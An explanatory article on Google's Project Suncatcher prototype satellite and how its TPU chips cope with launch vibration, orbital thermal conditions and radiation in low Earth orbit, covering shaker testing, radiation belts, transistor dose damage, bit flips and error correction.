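# Google's Suncatcher satellite and the survival of TPU chips in orbit

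## What did Google send into orbit, and why are ordinary AI chips being tested there?

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project on running AI computing on solar-powered satellites. Its first hardware in orbit is a refrigerator-sized prototype satellite, launched on 1 October 2026. Google developed it with Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. It carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs for training and running AI models and installs in its own data centers. Google made these chips for buildings with cooling systems and technicians, and the mission tests whether they keep working without either.

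The satellite was one of 130 payloads on SpaceX's Transporter-18 mission, according to Wall's *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today* (2026). NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) reports that the Falcon 9 rocket lifted off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California at 11:32 a.m. Pacific time. By the next day, Google had made contact and reported that the satellite was operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). Four weeks later, Google announced the first response from an AI model on board. The goal is a year of operation, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

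### What is on board

A TPU is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models use most. A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of weights by grids of input numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary processor does this a few numbers at a time. The core of a TPU is a square array of thousands of small multiplying circuits, with numbers entering at the edges. At each tick of the clock, every circuit multiplies the pair of numbers it holds, adds the product to a running total and passes its numbers to its neighbors, so the chip performs tens of thousands of multiplications per tick with few memory accesses.

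The weights reach the array from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processing chip, connected to it by thousands of very short links. In Trillium, the sixth generation of TPU (also called v6e), the HBM holds 32 gigabytes and delivers about 1,600 gigabytes per second. A language model answering a single query reads nearly all its weights for every word or piece of a word that it writes. A model with 16 gigabytes of weights could therefore write at most about 100 pieces a second on a Trillium chip, however fast the arithmetic. The weights stay in HBM for as long as the model runs, which makes it a large and long-lived target for radiation.

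A TPU needs a host to boot it and supply its work. The host is a conventional server computer, with its own processor and memory, that loads the model, sends queries to the TPUs and collects the answers. If the host crashes, the TPUs stop too, even if nothing is wrong with them. The hardware Google has put in orbit is therefore better thought of as a small server than as four chips.

NPR and Xinhua both describe the four flight chips as TPUs without saying which generation they are. Google tested its Trillium generation for radiation on the ground, according to project lead Travis Beals (2025) in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The flight chips may also be Trillium, since the team had already tested it, but that is only a guess. If they are another generation, the ground results apply less directly, because a different manufacturing process or type of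 memory can change how a chip responds to radiation.

The satellite generates up to 1 kilowatt, according to an earlier report cited in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). That takes about 2.5 square meters of solar panel at the 30 percent efficiency typical of spacecraft cells. It is not much power for data center hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the same class, can draw 700 watts by itself, not counting the host computer, the radio or the satellite's controls. Stanciuc says this power limit is why only one of the four TPUs can run at a time, for about 20 minutes. NPR gives 15 minutes and a different reason, the difficulty of getting rid of heat. Both limits may well apply, since nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat that has to be removed.

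### Why anyone would put a data center in orbit

Orbit is attractive because solar panels receive more sunlight there. Above the atmosphere, the Sun delivers about 1.36 kilowatts to every square meter that faces it. A panel that faced the Sun continuously for a year (8,766 hours) would receive nearly 12,000 kilowatt-hours per square meter. A panel on the ground at mid-latitude receives roughly 1,500, because of night, winter, clouds and the atmosphere. The ratio is about eight, which matches the "up to eight times" in Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space* and in Google's own statements.

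A satellite a few hundred kilometers up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and typically spends a third of that time in the Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries for about 15 periods of darkness a day. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids nearly all of this darkness. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane of an orbit would keep its direction relative to the stars, and its angle to the sunlight would change by about one degree a day as the Earth moved around the Sun. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane. For a low orbit tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, which passes close to the poles, this turn is about one degree a day in the direction needed to cancel the change. The satellite then crosses the equator at the same local solar times on every orbit. If engineers set those times to about six in the morning and six in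 the evening, the satellite follows the line between day and night, and its panels stay lit for about nine months of the year. In the other three, around one of the solstices, it passes briefly through the Earth's shadow on each orbit.

Google's long-term plan depends on this orbit. Beals describes clusters of satellites that carry TPUs and exchange data by laser. Large AI jobs need many chips working together, and the links would have to carry tens of terabits per second to match a data center on the ground. That requires far more light at the receiver than ordinary satellite links provide. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so Google proposes to fly the satellites very close together. Its example has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, with neighbors about 100 to 200 meters apart. A single pair of transceivers has reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction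 on a laboratory bench, but the prototype in orbit has no second satellite to link to and tests neither the laser links nor the close formation.

### Where the prototype actually is

NPR reported that the satellite would be in a sun-synchronous orbit where its panels would almost never be in shade, which describes a dawn-dusk orbit. The launch time is hard to reconcile with that, because a rocket bound for a dawn-dusk orbit would have had to leave near sunrise or sunset. A rocket places its payloads in an orbital plane that passes through the launch site at liftoff, so for a sun-synchronous orbit the hour of launch largely fixes the local solar time at which the satellite crosses the equator. The launch was at 11:32 a.m. Pacific daylight time, which is about 10:30 by the Sun at Vandenberg's longitude. A near-polar orbit that heads south from there crosses the equator shortly after ten in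 the morning, local solar time.

In a ten o'clock orbit, at any altitude between 500 and 650 kilometers, a satellite spends roughly 35 percent of each circuit in shadow, or a little over half an hour. Moving it to a dawn-dusk plane would mean turning the orbit by about 60 degrees, which takes far more propellant than a small satellite carries. Operators can also raise or lower the orbit and let its plane drift, but with a change of 100 kilometers the drift would take more than three years. Most likely, the prototype flies in an ordinary mid-morning orbit and the dawn-dusk description refers to the planned constellation. Stanciuc quotes Omar Sanseviero, who works on Google's Gemma models, as saying that the first model run used stored solar energy, which is consistent with a mid-morning orbit but doesn't prove it. Public tracking data would show which orbit the satellite is in.

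The altitude of 650 kilometers in Beals's 2025 post is for the modeled cluster of 81 satellites, not the prototype. Transporter flights usually release their payloads lower, between 500 and 600 kilometers.

The difference between the two orbits matters moderately for the chips' survival. Both orbits pass near the poles and through much the same radiation, but their thermal conditions differ more. A satellite in a mid-morning orbit passes through Earth's shadow 15 times a day all year, cooling and warming each time, while a dawn-dusk satellite does so only in its eclipse season. The prototype therefore undergoes more frequent temperature changes, which is harder on it, but it can also cool in the dark on every orbit, which a dawn-dusk satellite could not do for most of the year.

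### Why not use chips made for space?

Some chips are made for space. Makers of these radiation-hardened chips alter the materials or circuits so that radiation does less harm, then test the chips up to a stated limit. They may build the transistors on a layer of insulator, which prevents a type of short circuit that a passing particle can trigger. They may store each bit in a cell with extra transistors, so that one hit cannot flip it, or build a circuit in triplicate and take the majority result. These changes make a chip larger or slower, or increase its power use. The market is also small, so manufacturers have little reason to redo the design and testing for each new manufacturing process, and a successful part can stay in use for decades.

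The standard example is the RAD750 from BAE Systems, the main processor of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. At its top clock speed of 200 megahertz, it can complete one multiplication and one addition per tick, or 400 million operations per second. The H100 is a convenient comparison because Nvidia has published its manufacturing process and power draw, and because one is already in orbit on a satellite from the startup Starcloud.

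| | RAD750 (hardened) | Nvidia H100 (unhardened) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2001 | 2022 |
| Manufacturing process | 150 nanometers | 5-nanometer class |
| Transistors | 10.4 million | 80 billion |
| Peak operations per second | 400 million | 989 trillion |
| Power | about 5 watts | up to 700 watts |

The H100's peak rate is about 2.5 million times the RAD750's, so matching one H100 would take about that many RAD750s, which would draw 12 megawatts. Trillium, at 918 trillion operations per second, is close to the H100. Power is scarcer in orbit than on the ground, so work per watt is a more useful comparison than peak rate, and the H100 does about 18,000 times as much work per watt as the RAD750.

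This comparison is unfair to hardened chips. The RAD750 is a general-purpose control computer that was not designed to run AI models, and its figure is for 32-bit numbers, which are harder to multiply than the 16-bit numbers behind the accelerators' figures. Newer hardened chips are also faster. BAE's later RAD5545, built on a 45-nanometer process, reaches 3.7 billion operations per second. In 2024 Microchip, an American chipmaker, announced the PIC64-HPSC, a space processor it developed with NASA and specifies at about one trillion 16-bit operations per second. A TPU is roughly a thousand times faster than that chip, compared with millions of times faster than the RAD750. Matching one satellite of TPUs would still take about a thousand satellites carrying the hardened chips, which is why Google is trying its ordinary chips first.

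A second argument for testing ordinary chips is that they may not need as much protection in low orbit. BAE rates the hardened RAD750 for a total dose of at least 200,000 rad(Si), a unit of the radiation energy absorbed by silicon. Beals expects a shielded TPU in low Earth orbit to absorb about 750 rad(Si) in five years. The RAD750's rating is more than 260 times that dose, so most of its tolerance would go unused in low orbit. However, this argument covers only the slow damage that builds up with dose. Even where the total dose is low, a single particle can corrupt a result or crash a chip on the first day.

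### Three questions and a changed plan

According to NPR, Google says it wants to learn whether the TPUs can withstand the launch, and then the radiation and extreme temperatures in orbit. A circuit board from a data center has to survive the vibration and acceleration of launch, and much of that result is known within minutes of liftoff. Judging the effect of radiation means measuring how often particles cause errors and whether the chips degrade, so the result depends on how long the chips run and how many there are. The satellite also has to cool a working TPU with no air around it, and each run of the chips gives some evidence of whether it can. Beals called the mission "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all.

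Google originally planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, as *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) announced in November 2025. Planet, which was to build and operate them, said they would fly in tandem with a high-speed link between them and use the same basic spacecraft design as its planned Owl imaging satellites. De Selding, in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*, added that they would have extended solar arrays. Only one satellite flew in October 2026, some months ahead of that deadline, and it had no second satellite to link to. The pair is now due in 2027. According to Stanciuc, it will generate more power and test the laser links, provided that the chips on the first satellite hold up.

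Flying one satellite before the pair makes engineering sense because Google can study the computers alone. If the pair had flown first and the link had failed, Google might have struggled to tell whether the fault was in the optics or the computers. The schedule leaves little time to act on the results, though. The first satellite's year runs until October 2027, so if the pair is to launch in 2027, Google will have to settle most of the pair's design using only a few months of data.

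## What does a rocket launch do to a circuit board, and how was the hardware tested for it?

Launch is the shortest of the stresses on the TPUs. A Falcon 9 takes about ten minutes to reach low Earth orbit, and the worst shaking lasts only a minute or two. Engineers have reproduced launch vibration on the ground for decades, so a team with a good test laboratory can find most mechanical faults before the flight. Google's difficulty is that data center boards are designed only to survive a truck ride in foam packaging and then sit still for years.

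### The loads of a ten-minute ascent

The engines' thrust produces a sustained acceleration, which increases as the rocket burns propellant and gets lighter. Google puts this load at up to 10 g, or ten times the force of gravity, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. That is high for this rocket, whose crewed flights peak at about 4 g. The figure may be a design load, which includes vibration as well as the sustained acceleration. For example, SpaceX's *Rideshare Payload User's Guide* (2022) requires a 260-kilogram satellite to withstand 11 g across its mounting axis combined with 2.5 g along it.

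Random vibration comes from the engines' uneven burning and roar, and from air rushing past the rocket. It contains all frequencies from about 20 to 2,000 cycles per second (hertz) at once. Engineers describe it by its power spectral density, the mean square of the acceleration in each one-hertz slice of frequency, in units of g²/Hz. Adding up the slices and taking the square root gives the overall strength in g rms (root mean square). SpaceX's level is 0.015 g²/Hz from 50 to 700 hertz and twice that around 900 hertz, totaling 5.57 g rms.

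The noise inside the rocket's nose cone reaches 139.3 decibels, a pressure swing of about 185 pascals. This pushes and pulls on each square meter with roughly the weight of 19 kilograms. The NASA standard NASA-STD-7001 distinguishes noise that acts on the hardware directly from noise that arrives as vibration through the structure. Solar panels take much of the direct noise because they are large and light. Nearly all the noise that reaches a circuit board inside a closed box arrives through the structure.

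Shock comes from sudden releases, when the nose cone opens and when the satellites separate. SpaceX's level is 1,000 g at frequencies from 1,000 to 10,000 hertz. This figure is the peak acceleration of an imaginary small mass on a spring tuned to each frequency. At 1,000 hertz, a peak of 1,000 g moves the mass only a quarter of a millimeter. Shock can crack brittle parts such as quartz crystals and ceramic capacitors, but it weakens at every bolted joint on its way to the board.

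Falcon 9 is fairly gentle for a rocket. SpaceX's *Payload accommodations* attributes this to liquid-fueled engines that can throttle down, a single separation between stages, and separation systems that use gas pressure. SpaceX still requires customers to test for some of these loads and advises them to test for the rest. The table gives the levels for a customer who tests the satellite that will fly.

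| Load | SpaceX's expected level in flight | Test level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined acceleration (260 kg satellite) | 11 g across the mounting axis with 2.5 g along it, or 2 g with 5 g | 1.25 times flight level | Required |
| Random vibration | 5.57 g rms | 3 decibels above flight level, one minute on each of three axes | Required |
| Acoustic noise | 139.3 decibels | 3 decibels above flight level, one minute | Advised |
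| Shock | 1,000 g peak response | 3 decibels above flight level, twice on each axis | Advised |

Adding three decibels doubles the power and multiplies the acceleration by about 1.4, so the random vibration test runs at 7.9 g rms. These levels are from the October 2022 edition of the guide, and SpaceX may have changed them before the 2026 flight.

### Why a part can shake harder than the rocket

Every part that can bend has a natural frequency at which it vibrates most easily. If its mounts shake at that frequency, the part resonates: each push adds to the last, as on a playground swing, and the motion builds until friction removes energy as fast as the shaking supplies it. The ratio of the part's motion to that of its mounts is called Q, so a circuit board with a Q of 12 shakes 12 times as hard as the frame that holds it. Random vibration contains every frequency in its range, including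 the board's natural frequency.

Miles' equation estimates the result. John Miles published it in 1954, in a paper on metal fatigue:

g_rms = √((π/2) × f × Q × P)

Here f is the natural frequency in hertz, Q is the amplification and P is the power spectral density at the mounts. A resonating part responds mainly to a narrow band of frequencies, effectively (π/2) × f/Q wide. Within this band its motion is Q times that of the mounts, so the power is Q² times as great. Multiplying the width by Q² and P gives the mean square acceleration, whose square root is g_rms.

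Suppose a board has a natural frequency of 400 hertz and a Q of 12, and its mounts vibrate at 0.1 g²/Hz. These inputs are illustrative, not Google's. The effective band is 52 hertz wide, and the formula gives √754, or about 27 g rms. Because the motion is random, its peaks are higher than this. Engineers commonly design for three times the rms value (three sigma), which NASA's general environmental testing standard, *GSFC-STD-7000B*, sets as the minimum for calculating peaks. Here that is 82 g, and the board's acceleration would exceed it a few hundred times in a minute.

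The mounts in this example vibrate at more than six times SpaceX's density of 0.015 g²/Hz, because the satellite's structure amplifies the vibration before it reaches the board. If the board were bolted straight to the rocket, its three-sigma peaks would be only about 32 g. Rojas reports that, according to Google, individual components can experience 50 to 100 g. To produce those peaks, the satellite's structure would have to multiply the motion by between 1.6 and 3 at the board's frequency. Amplification of that size is quite ordinary, so Google's figures look consistent with a normal launch.

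Vibration during testing can be much stronger in one direction than another. LASP, a space laboratory at the University of Colorado, reports that during qualification testing a small student satellite, the Colorado Student Space Weather Experiment, reached 9.3 g rms on its vertical axis and 13.3 and 18.3 g rms on the other two. A test on a single axis could easily have missed the highest level, which was about twice the lowest.

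Miles' equation treats the board as one mass on one spring and assumes the input vibration is equally strong at all frequencies near resonance. Real boards have several resonances, and so do the frames that hold them. If a board and its frame share a natural frequency, the board amplifies vibration that the frame has already amplified, so designers try to keep the two frequencies at least a factor of two apart.

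### What breaks on a data center board

Solder joints under large chip packages are probably the main worry. A package like the TPU's is a stiff square several centimeters across, attached to the board by a grid of thousands of small solder balls. When the board bends, the package does not bend with it, so the solder stretches, especially near the corners. One bend does no visible harm, but a board vibrating at 400 hertz bends 24,000 times a minute, and a crack can grow a little each time.

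The strain on the solder depends on how far the board bends, and acceleration is a poor guide to that. In the example above, peaks of 82 g correspond to a movement of only 0.13 millimeters. If an engineer stiffens the board with metal ribs and extra screws until its natural frequency doubles to 800 hertz, Miles' equation gives higher peaks, about 117 g. But a given acceleration involves much less movement at a higher frequency, so the board bends only 0.045 millimeters, about a third as far, and its solder lasts longer. We therefore can't tell much about the strain on the joints from Google's range of 50 to 100 g unless we also know the frequency.

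A heatsink for a server chip can weigh half a kilogram. At 82 g it pulls on its screws in alternating directions with a force of about 400 newtons, the weight of a 41-kilogram object. This can loosen the screws, bend the board or crush an edge of the chip. A lighter heatsink would reduce the force. Tall metal fins are useless in space, where there is no air to blow through them, so a designer can replace them with a lighter flat plate that carries the heat away. If the plate is bolted down at enough points, it also stiffens the board.

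Connectors rely on springs that press metal contacts together. Vibration can work a plug loose or rub the plating off the contacts. A connector that stays loose is a problem, but brief interruptions during the ascent should not matter, because SpaceX requires customers to check that a satellite cannot switch itself on before separation. Most servers also hold their main memory on narrow boards that stand on edge in slots and can wobble. If Google's host was built this way, the engineers would have needed to clamp those boards or solder the memory directly to the main board.

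The high-bandwidth memory is probably safer than the larger parts, even though only tiny solder bumps join its thin slices of silicon. Each stack weighs about a fifth of a gram, so even an acceleration of 100 g loads it with only the weight of about 20 grams, spread over thousands of bumps. The stack is also too small and stiff to resonate at launch frequencies. It is more likely to be damaged if the board bends the whole package from below or a heatsink presses on it unevenly from above.

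Engineers also stake parts, which means putting adhesive at the corners of a package or around the base of a tall part so that the glue carries some of the load. They can also fill the whole gap under a package with resin. Both methods make the board harder to repair, and the wrong adhesive can strain the solder when the temperature changes.

Soft mounts could also isolate the electronics from the shaking, but rubber conducts heat badly, and the TPUs need to shed a lot of it. The mounts can't be very soft either, because SpaceX rejects any satellite with a natural frequency below 40 hertz.

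### Google's shaker test

A week before the launch, *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) described the ground tests. According to Rojas, the team shook the satellite intensely on all three axes, at frequencies meant to match those of a rocket launch. *Google's first prototype satellite is going up* (Korolov, 2026) reports that the TPUs withstood the vibration and acceleration expected at launch.

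Google has published almost nothing else about this test. It has not released the vibration spectrum, the duration or the list of parts that reached 50 to 100 g, and it has not said whether those values were measured or calculated. It also has not said whether anything broke, or how much the engineers had to change the data center board. The extent of those changes matters most for judging whether ordinary AI hardware can go to space, because a standard TPU board that passed unchanged would be a much stronger result than a TPU chip on a new board built for the purpose.

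If SpaceX's 2022 rules still applied, Google had to shake the complete satellite for at least a minute on each axis. Because the satellite was a one-off prototype, Google most likely tested the flight satellite at 7.9 g rms. The alternative was to build a second satellite, test it at twice the flight acceleration for two minutes per axis, and then test the flight satellite at the flight level.

SpaceX also restricts notching, which means reducing the shaker's vibration at a resonance. Engineers may do this to keep the whole satellite within its design load, but not to protect a part inside it, so Google could not have used notching to protect a weak TPU board.

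SpaceX's required tests exist to protect the rocket and the other satellites, and its guide doesn't require customers to show that a computer works afterward. A satellite with four failed TPUs could pass if nothing came loose. NASA's standard uses the same vibration margin for a flight unit, 3 decibels for one minute per axis, but it also calls for performance tests before and after the shaking. It recommends 1,000 hours of operation before launch, with the last 350 free of failures. A chip in a laboratory could run that long in six weeks. In orbit, where a TPU runs for only 15 to 20 minutes at a time, it would take 3,000 to 4,000 runs.

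Other projects have given a little more detail about their tests. For SunRISE, a NASA mission of six small satellites, engineers loaded each one with propellant to match its launch weight, shook it on three axes and checked that it worked before and after. All six passed, according to JPL's *NASA's SunRISE SmallSats Ace Tests, Moving Closer to Launch*. In Australia, a university team tested a satellite called Optimus under the same SpaceX guide that applies to rideshare customers like Google. The team used a dummy satellite to rehearse the test and put motion sensors at 18 places on the real one, according to UTS's *Space Machines Company*. Similar readings from Google's satellite would show how hard the TPU boards shook.

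### What a power-up after launch can prove

*Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced the satellite's arrival about five hours after liftoff. Radio contact the next day showed that its basic systems had survived, but the TPUs could not be checked until Google switched them on. Four weeks after launch, an AI model running on one of the TPUs produced an answer. This is good evidence that the chip survived, because the answer required a working host, a working TPU, memory that could hold the model and sound connections between them. Only one TPU runs at a time, so the answer is no evidence about the other three.

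A chip can also work despite damaged solder joints. Many of the solder balls under a large package carry power or ground in parallel, so a few can fail without affecting the results. A cracked joint may still conduct while its two halves touch, then fail months later after repeated heating and cooling. The shaker test also fatigues the joints. Engineers often assume that fatigue damage grows with the fourth to sixth power of the stress, so a minute at 1.4 times the flight level would use up as much of a joint's life as four to eight minutes at the flight level. If Google tested the flight satellite, the test may have worn the solder more than the launch did. *MSFC-STD-3676B*, a standard from NASA's Marshall center, takes fatigue into account in setting how long a qualification test must last.

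The sample is also tiny. Even if all four TPUs work and each counts as an independent trial, the true failure rate could be as high as 53 percent at 95 percent confidence. The chips are not fully independent, because they shared one satellite and one launch. The ground test and the Nvidia H100 that Starcloud had already launched on a Falcon 9 are among the reasons to expect a much lower rate. But an operator planning thousands of satellites would care about a failure rate of 1 percent, and ruling that out takes about 300 chips in a row without a failure. Google can test that many chips far more cheaply on a shaker than on a rocket, and it can also keep shaking the boards until they break.

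## How does radiation in low Earth orbit harm a chip?

Throughout a chip's time in orbit, the radiation it absorbs slowly degrades its transistors, and single particles can cause sudden faults. These faults are probably the bigger problem for ordinary chips in low Earth orbit.

### What a near-polar satellite flies through

Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in two ring-shaped regions, the Van Allen belts. The protons have energies up to several hundred MeV (million electron volts), according to *Overview of energetic particle radiation environment and effects*, a chapter of a European standard for spacecraft designers, available from SPENVIS, the European Space Agency's online service for modeling radiation in space. Low satellites fly beneath most of the inner belt, where these protons are concentrated. But the magnetic field is tilted and off-center, so the inner belt comes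 closest to the ground over a region called the South Atlantic Anomaly.

A near-polar satellite crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly on several of its 15 daily orbits, for about ten minutes each time. It encounters nearly all its trapped protons there, and many of its memory errors occur there too. On UoSAT-2, a small British satellite in a low polar orbit, bit flips were so concentrated over the South Atlantic that *Proton induced upsets in the low altitude polar orbit* attributed most of them to trapped protons. *Disturbances from Single Event Upsets in the GRACE Follow-On Laser Ranging Interferometer* (2023), a study of two satellites that map Earth's gravity, reports that roughly half of memory errors usually occur in the anomaly. The share varies with the orbit and the type of memory.

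Trapped electrons reach only a few MeV. The outer radiation belt, which is mostly electrons, follows the magnetic field lines down to low altitude at latitudes above about 50 degrees. A satellite like Google's prototype spends more than 40 percent of its time at those latitudes.

Galactic cosmic rays come from outside the solar system. Most are protons, but some are heavier nuclei, such as iron, that have lost all their electrons. Their energies range from hundreds of millions to billions of electron volts. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of them near the equator. Near the poles they arrive almost unweakened, according to SPENVIS's *Tailoring guidelines*. A few cosmic rays cross each square centimeter per second, so perhaps a dozen or two pass through a large chip every second, nearly all without effect.

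The Sun adds bursts of protons and heavier ions, lasting hours to days, after flares or when it throws out clouds of gas. These particles reach a satellite mainly at high latitudes. A large burst can sharply raise the error rate for a day or two, but it matters less for long-term damage. Minow (2024), in *Radiation Environments for Low Earth Orbit Space Stations*, found that trapped protons and electrons always contribute more to the dose over long periods, even in steeply tilted orbits.

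According to SPENVIS's *The South Atlantic Anomaly*, the anomaly is the only significant source of radiation in orbits tilted less than about 40 degrees and below about 800 kilometers. The near-polar orbit that would give Google's planned satellites almost constant sunlight would also expose them to the polar electrons, most of the cosmic rays and the solar bursts.

### How the solar cycle and altitude change the exposure

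The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years. An active Sun produces more bursts of energetic protons and ions, but it weakens the two steady sources, cosmic rays and trapped protons. The solar wind keeps out more cosmic rays, and the Sun's extra ultraviolet light heats and expands the upper atmosphere, so trapped protons run into more air and disappear sooner.

Bruno, Martucci and colleagues (2021), in *Solar-Cycle Variations of South-Atlantic Anomaly Proton Intensities Measured With The PAMELA Mission*, tracked protons in the anomaly from 2006 to 2014. Their detector flew on a Russian satellite between 350 and 610 kilometers up, about the height at which Transporter flights release their payloads. On the lowest field lines they studied, the number of protons between 80 and 136 MeV fell by about 80 percent from peak to low point, while the number above 1 GeV fell by less than 20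 percent. *Spatial distribution of high-energy protons in the inner radiation belt* (2016), which used another instrument on the same satellite, found five to seven times fewer protons near 50 MeV at solar maximum than at solar minimum. The two results agree fairly well, since a fall of 80 percent is a factor of five.

Solar activity last peaked around late 2024, and the number of trapped protons recovers slowly as the Sun quiets. The prototype's year in orbit, from October 2026, will therefore probably expose it to fewer trapped protons than a year near the next solar minimum, around 2030. Google would need to correct for this difference before applying the prototype's error rates to a later fleet.

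Satellites also encounter more trapped protons at higher altitudes, because they fly deeper into the belt. At the 650 kilometers that Google modeled for its cluster, a satellite would encounter perhaps twice as many as at 525 kilometers. The solar cycle also reduces proton numbers less at higher altitudes, where there is less air to absorb the protons.

### Why thicker aluminum barely helps

Aluminum stops the trapped electrons well because their energies are low. A 1 MeV electron travels about 2 millimeters in aluminum, and a 4 MeV electron travels a little over 9. As they slow down, some of the electrons give off X-rays that pass through the shield, but the dose from these is small.

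Trapped protons have up to a hundred times as much energy. A 67 MeV proton penetrates about 18 millimeters of aluminum or 6.5 millimeters of copper, according to Google's Suncatcher paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The range grows faster than the energy, so a 200 MeV proton penetrates about 12 centimeters of aluminum. An aluminum shield 10 millimeters thick stops protons up to about 48 MeV. Doubling the thickness raises that limit only to about 71 MeV and adds 27 kilograms per square meter. Most cosmic rays would pass through either shield, and some would break nuclei in the metal, sending fragments and neutrons toward the chip.

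*Low altitude dose measurements from APEX, CRRES and DMSP* drew on data from three satellite programs and concluded that adding aluminum shielding beyond about a quarter of an inch (6 millimeters) does little to reduce the dose in low orbits. Google's estimate of 150 rad(Si) a year already assumes 10 millimeters, so thicker shielding would help little. The chips and software have to cope with the radiation that still gets through.

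### How dose wears out a transistor

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Its control electrode, the gate, sits on a thin layer of insulator above a channel of silicon. In the most common type, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel, and the channel conducts when the voltage exceeds a level called the threshold.

When a particle crosses the insulator, it knocks electrons loose and leaves positively charged vacancies, or holes. Some electrons and holes recombine immediately. The remaining electrons leave within picoseconds, but the holes move slowly, and some get stuck in defects near the silicon. Their positive charge then acts like a small, permanent gate voltage. Transistors that switch on with a positive voltage now do so at too low a voltage and may leak current even when they should be off. Transistors that switch on with a negative voltage become harder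 to turn on, which slows the circuit.

The size of the shift depends on the thickness of the insulator. If every hole stayed and stuck right beside the silicon, the shift in threshold voltage would be

ΔV = q × g × D × t² / ε

Here q is the charge of one hole, g is the number of holes that each rad creates per cubic centimeter (about 8 trillion), D is the dose, t is the thickness and ε is the insulator's permittivity, which measures how it responds to an electric field. The shift grows with the square of the thickness, because a thicker layer produces more holes and each hole has more effect when it sits farther from the gate. For the 750 rad that Google expects in five years, an old transistor with 100 nanometers of oxide would shift by at most 0.28 volts, enough to upset many circuits. With 2 nanometers, about the thickness in a modern processor, the shift would be 0.1 millivolts, on a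 chip that runs at around 0.75 volts. The real shift would be even smaller, because electrons from the silicon can cross such a thin layer and neutralize the holes.

Modern chips still have thick insulators in the trenches that separate neighboring transistors. Charge trapped in a trench wall can open a leakage path along the edge of a transistor, which usually becomes a problem long before the threshold voltage shifts. The chip then draws more power and runs hotter. Leakage also harms dynamic memory, the type used in HBM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and must refresh it many times a second. If the charge drains too fast, the bit is lost before the next refresh.

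Some of this damage heals over hours to years. Heat frees some of the trapped holes, and electrons from the silicon neutralize others. A dose spread over five years therefore usually does less harm to a digital chip than the same dose delivered in an afternoon at a test facility. But the recovery is only partial, because radiation also creates defects at the silicon's surface that heal slowly or not at all. Some of the transistors in voltage regulators degrade more when the dose arrives slowly, so a quick beam test can overstate how much radiation a TPU board's power supply can tolerate.

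In-flight evidence also suggests that the radiation dose in low orbits is manageable. ESA's *Swarm vs. space radiation the first 10 years* examines memory on three near-polar satellites over 3,327 days and reports that accumulated damage stayed low. The satellites' computers were designed for space, so the result is better evidence about the environment than about how a TPU would respond to it.

### How one particle flips a bit

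A charged particle crossing silicon frees electrons along its path and leaves a narrow track of charge. Linear energy transfer (LET) measures how dense the track is, as the energy the particle loses per unit of distance divided by the density of the material. Its usual unit is MeV·cm²/mg. In silicon, an LET of 1 means the particle loses 0.23 MeV per micrometer. Freeing one electron takes about 3.6 electron volts, so each micrometer yields about 64,000 electrons, or about 10 femtocoulombs of charge.

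If the track of charge left by a particle passes near a switched-off transistor, the electric field there pulls in charge within picoseconds, and more diffuses in afterward. This makes the voltage there jump briefly. In static memory (SRAM), which TPUs and other processors use for fast on-chip storage, a cell holds its bit with two small amplifiers in a loop, each keeping the other in its state. If the jump is large enough and lasts long enough, it travels around the loop and the cell settles in the opposite state. The cell is undamaged, and the next write replaces the wrong bit.

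The critical charge is the smallest charge that flips the bit. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* (Chatterjee, 2020) cites simulations in which it fell from 1.8 femtocoulombs in a 28-nanometer storage circuit to 0.9 in a 16-nanometer one. A fast iron nucleus among the cosmic rays has an LET of about 1 and releases well over the critical charge within a micrometer. When the nucleus has nearly stopped, its LET is close to 30.

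A 100 MeV proton has a linear energy transfer (LET) of only about 0.006 MeV·cm²/mg, so it frees about 0.06 femtocoulombs of charge per micrometer of silicon, far too little to flip a typical memory cell. Protons do most of their harm by hitting an atomic nucleus. The nucleus recoils or breaks up, and the pieces, with LETs up to about 14, ionize the silicon densely for a few micrometers. Only about one proton in 100,000 strikes a nucleus close enough to the transistors to matter, but protons are so numerous in the South Atlantic Anomaly that they still cause many of the errors in low Earth orbit. A proton that has almost stopped can also flip a very sensitive cell directly, which has become more of a concern as the charge needed to flip a cell has fallen.

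### How a memory repairs a flipped bit

Over three years, memory chips on the Jason-2 ocean satellite had about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ bit flips per bit per day, according to *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024). At that rate, the 32 gigabytes of HBM on a Trillium chip would have about 120,000 flipped bits a day. The TPU's actual rate could be quite different, because Jason-2 flew much higher than Suncatcher would, at over 1,300 kilometers, and used older memory. But even memory 10,000 times less sensitive would have about 12 flipped bits a day.

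Computers deal with flipped bits by storing extra bits. The classic method, a Hamming code, adds three check bits to four data bits and numbers the positions 1 to 7. Check A covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check B covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; and check C covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The memory sets the check bits so that each group has an even number of ones.

Suppose a particle flips the bit in position 6. Group A still has an even number of 1s, but groups B and C now have an odd number. Groups A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the odd groups add up to the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6. The circuit then flips that bit back.

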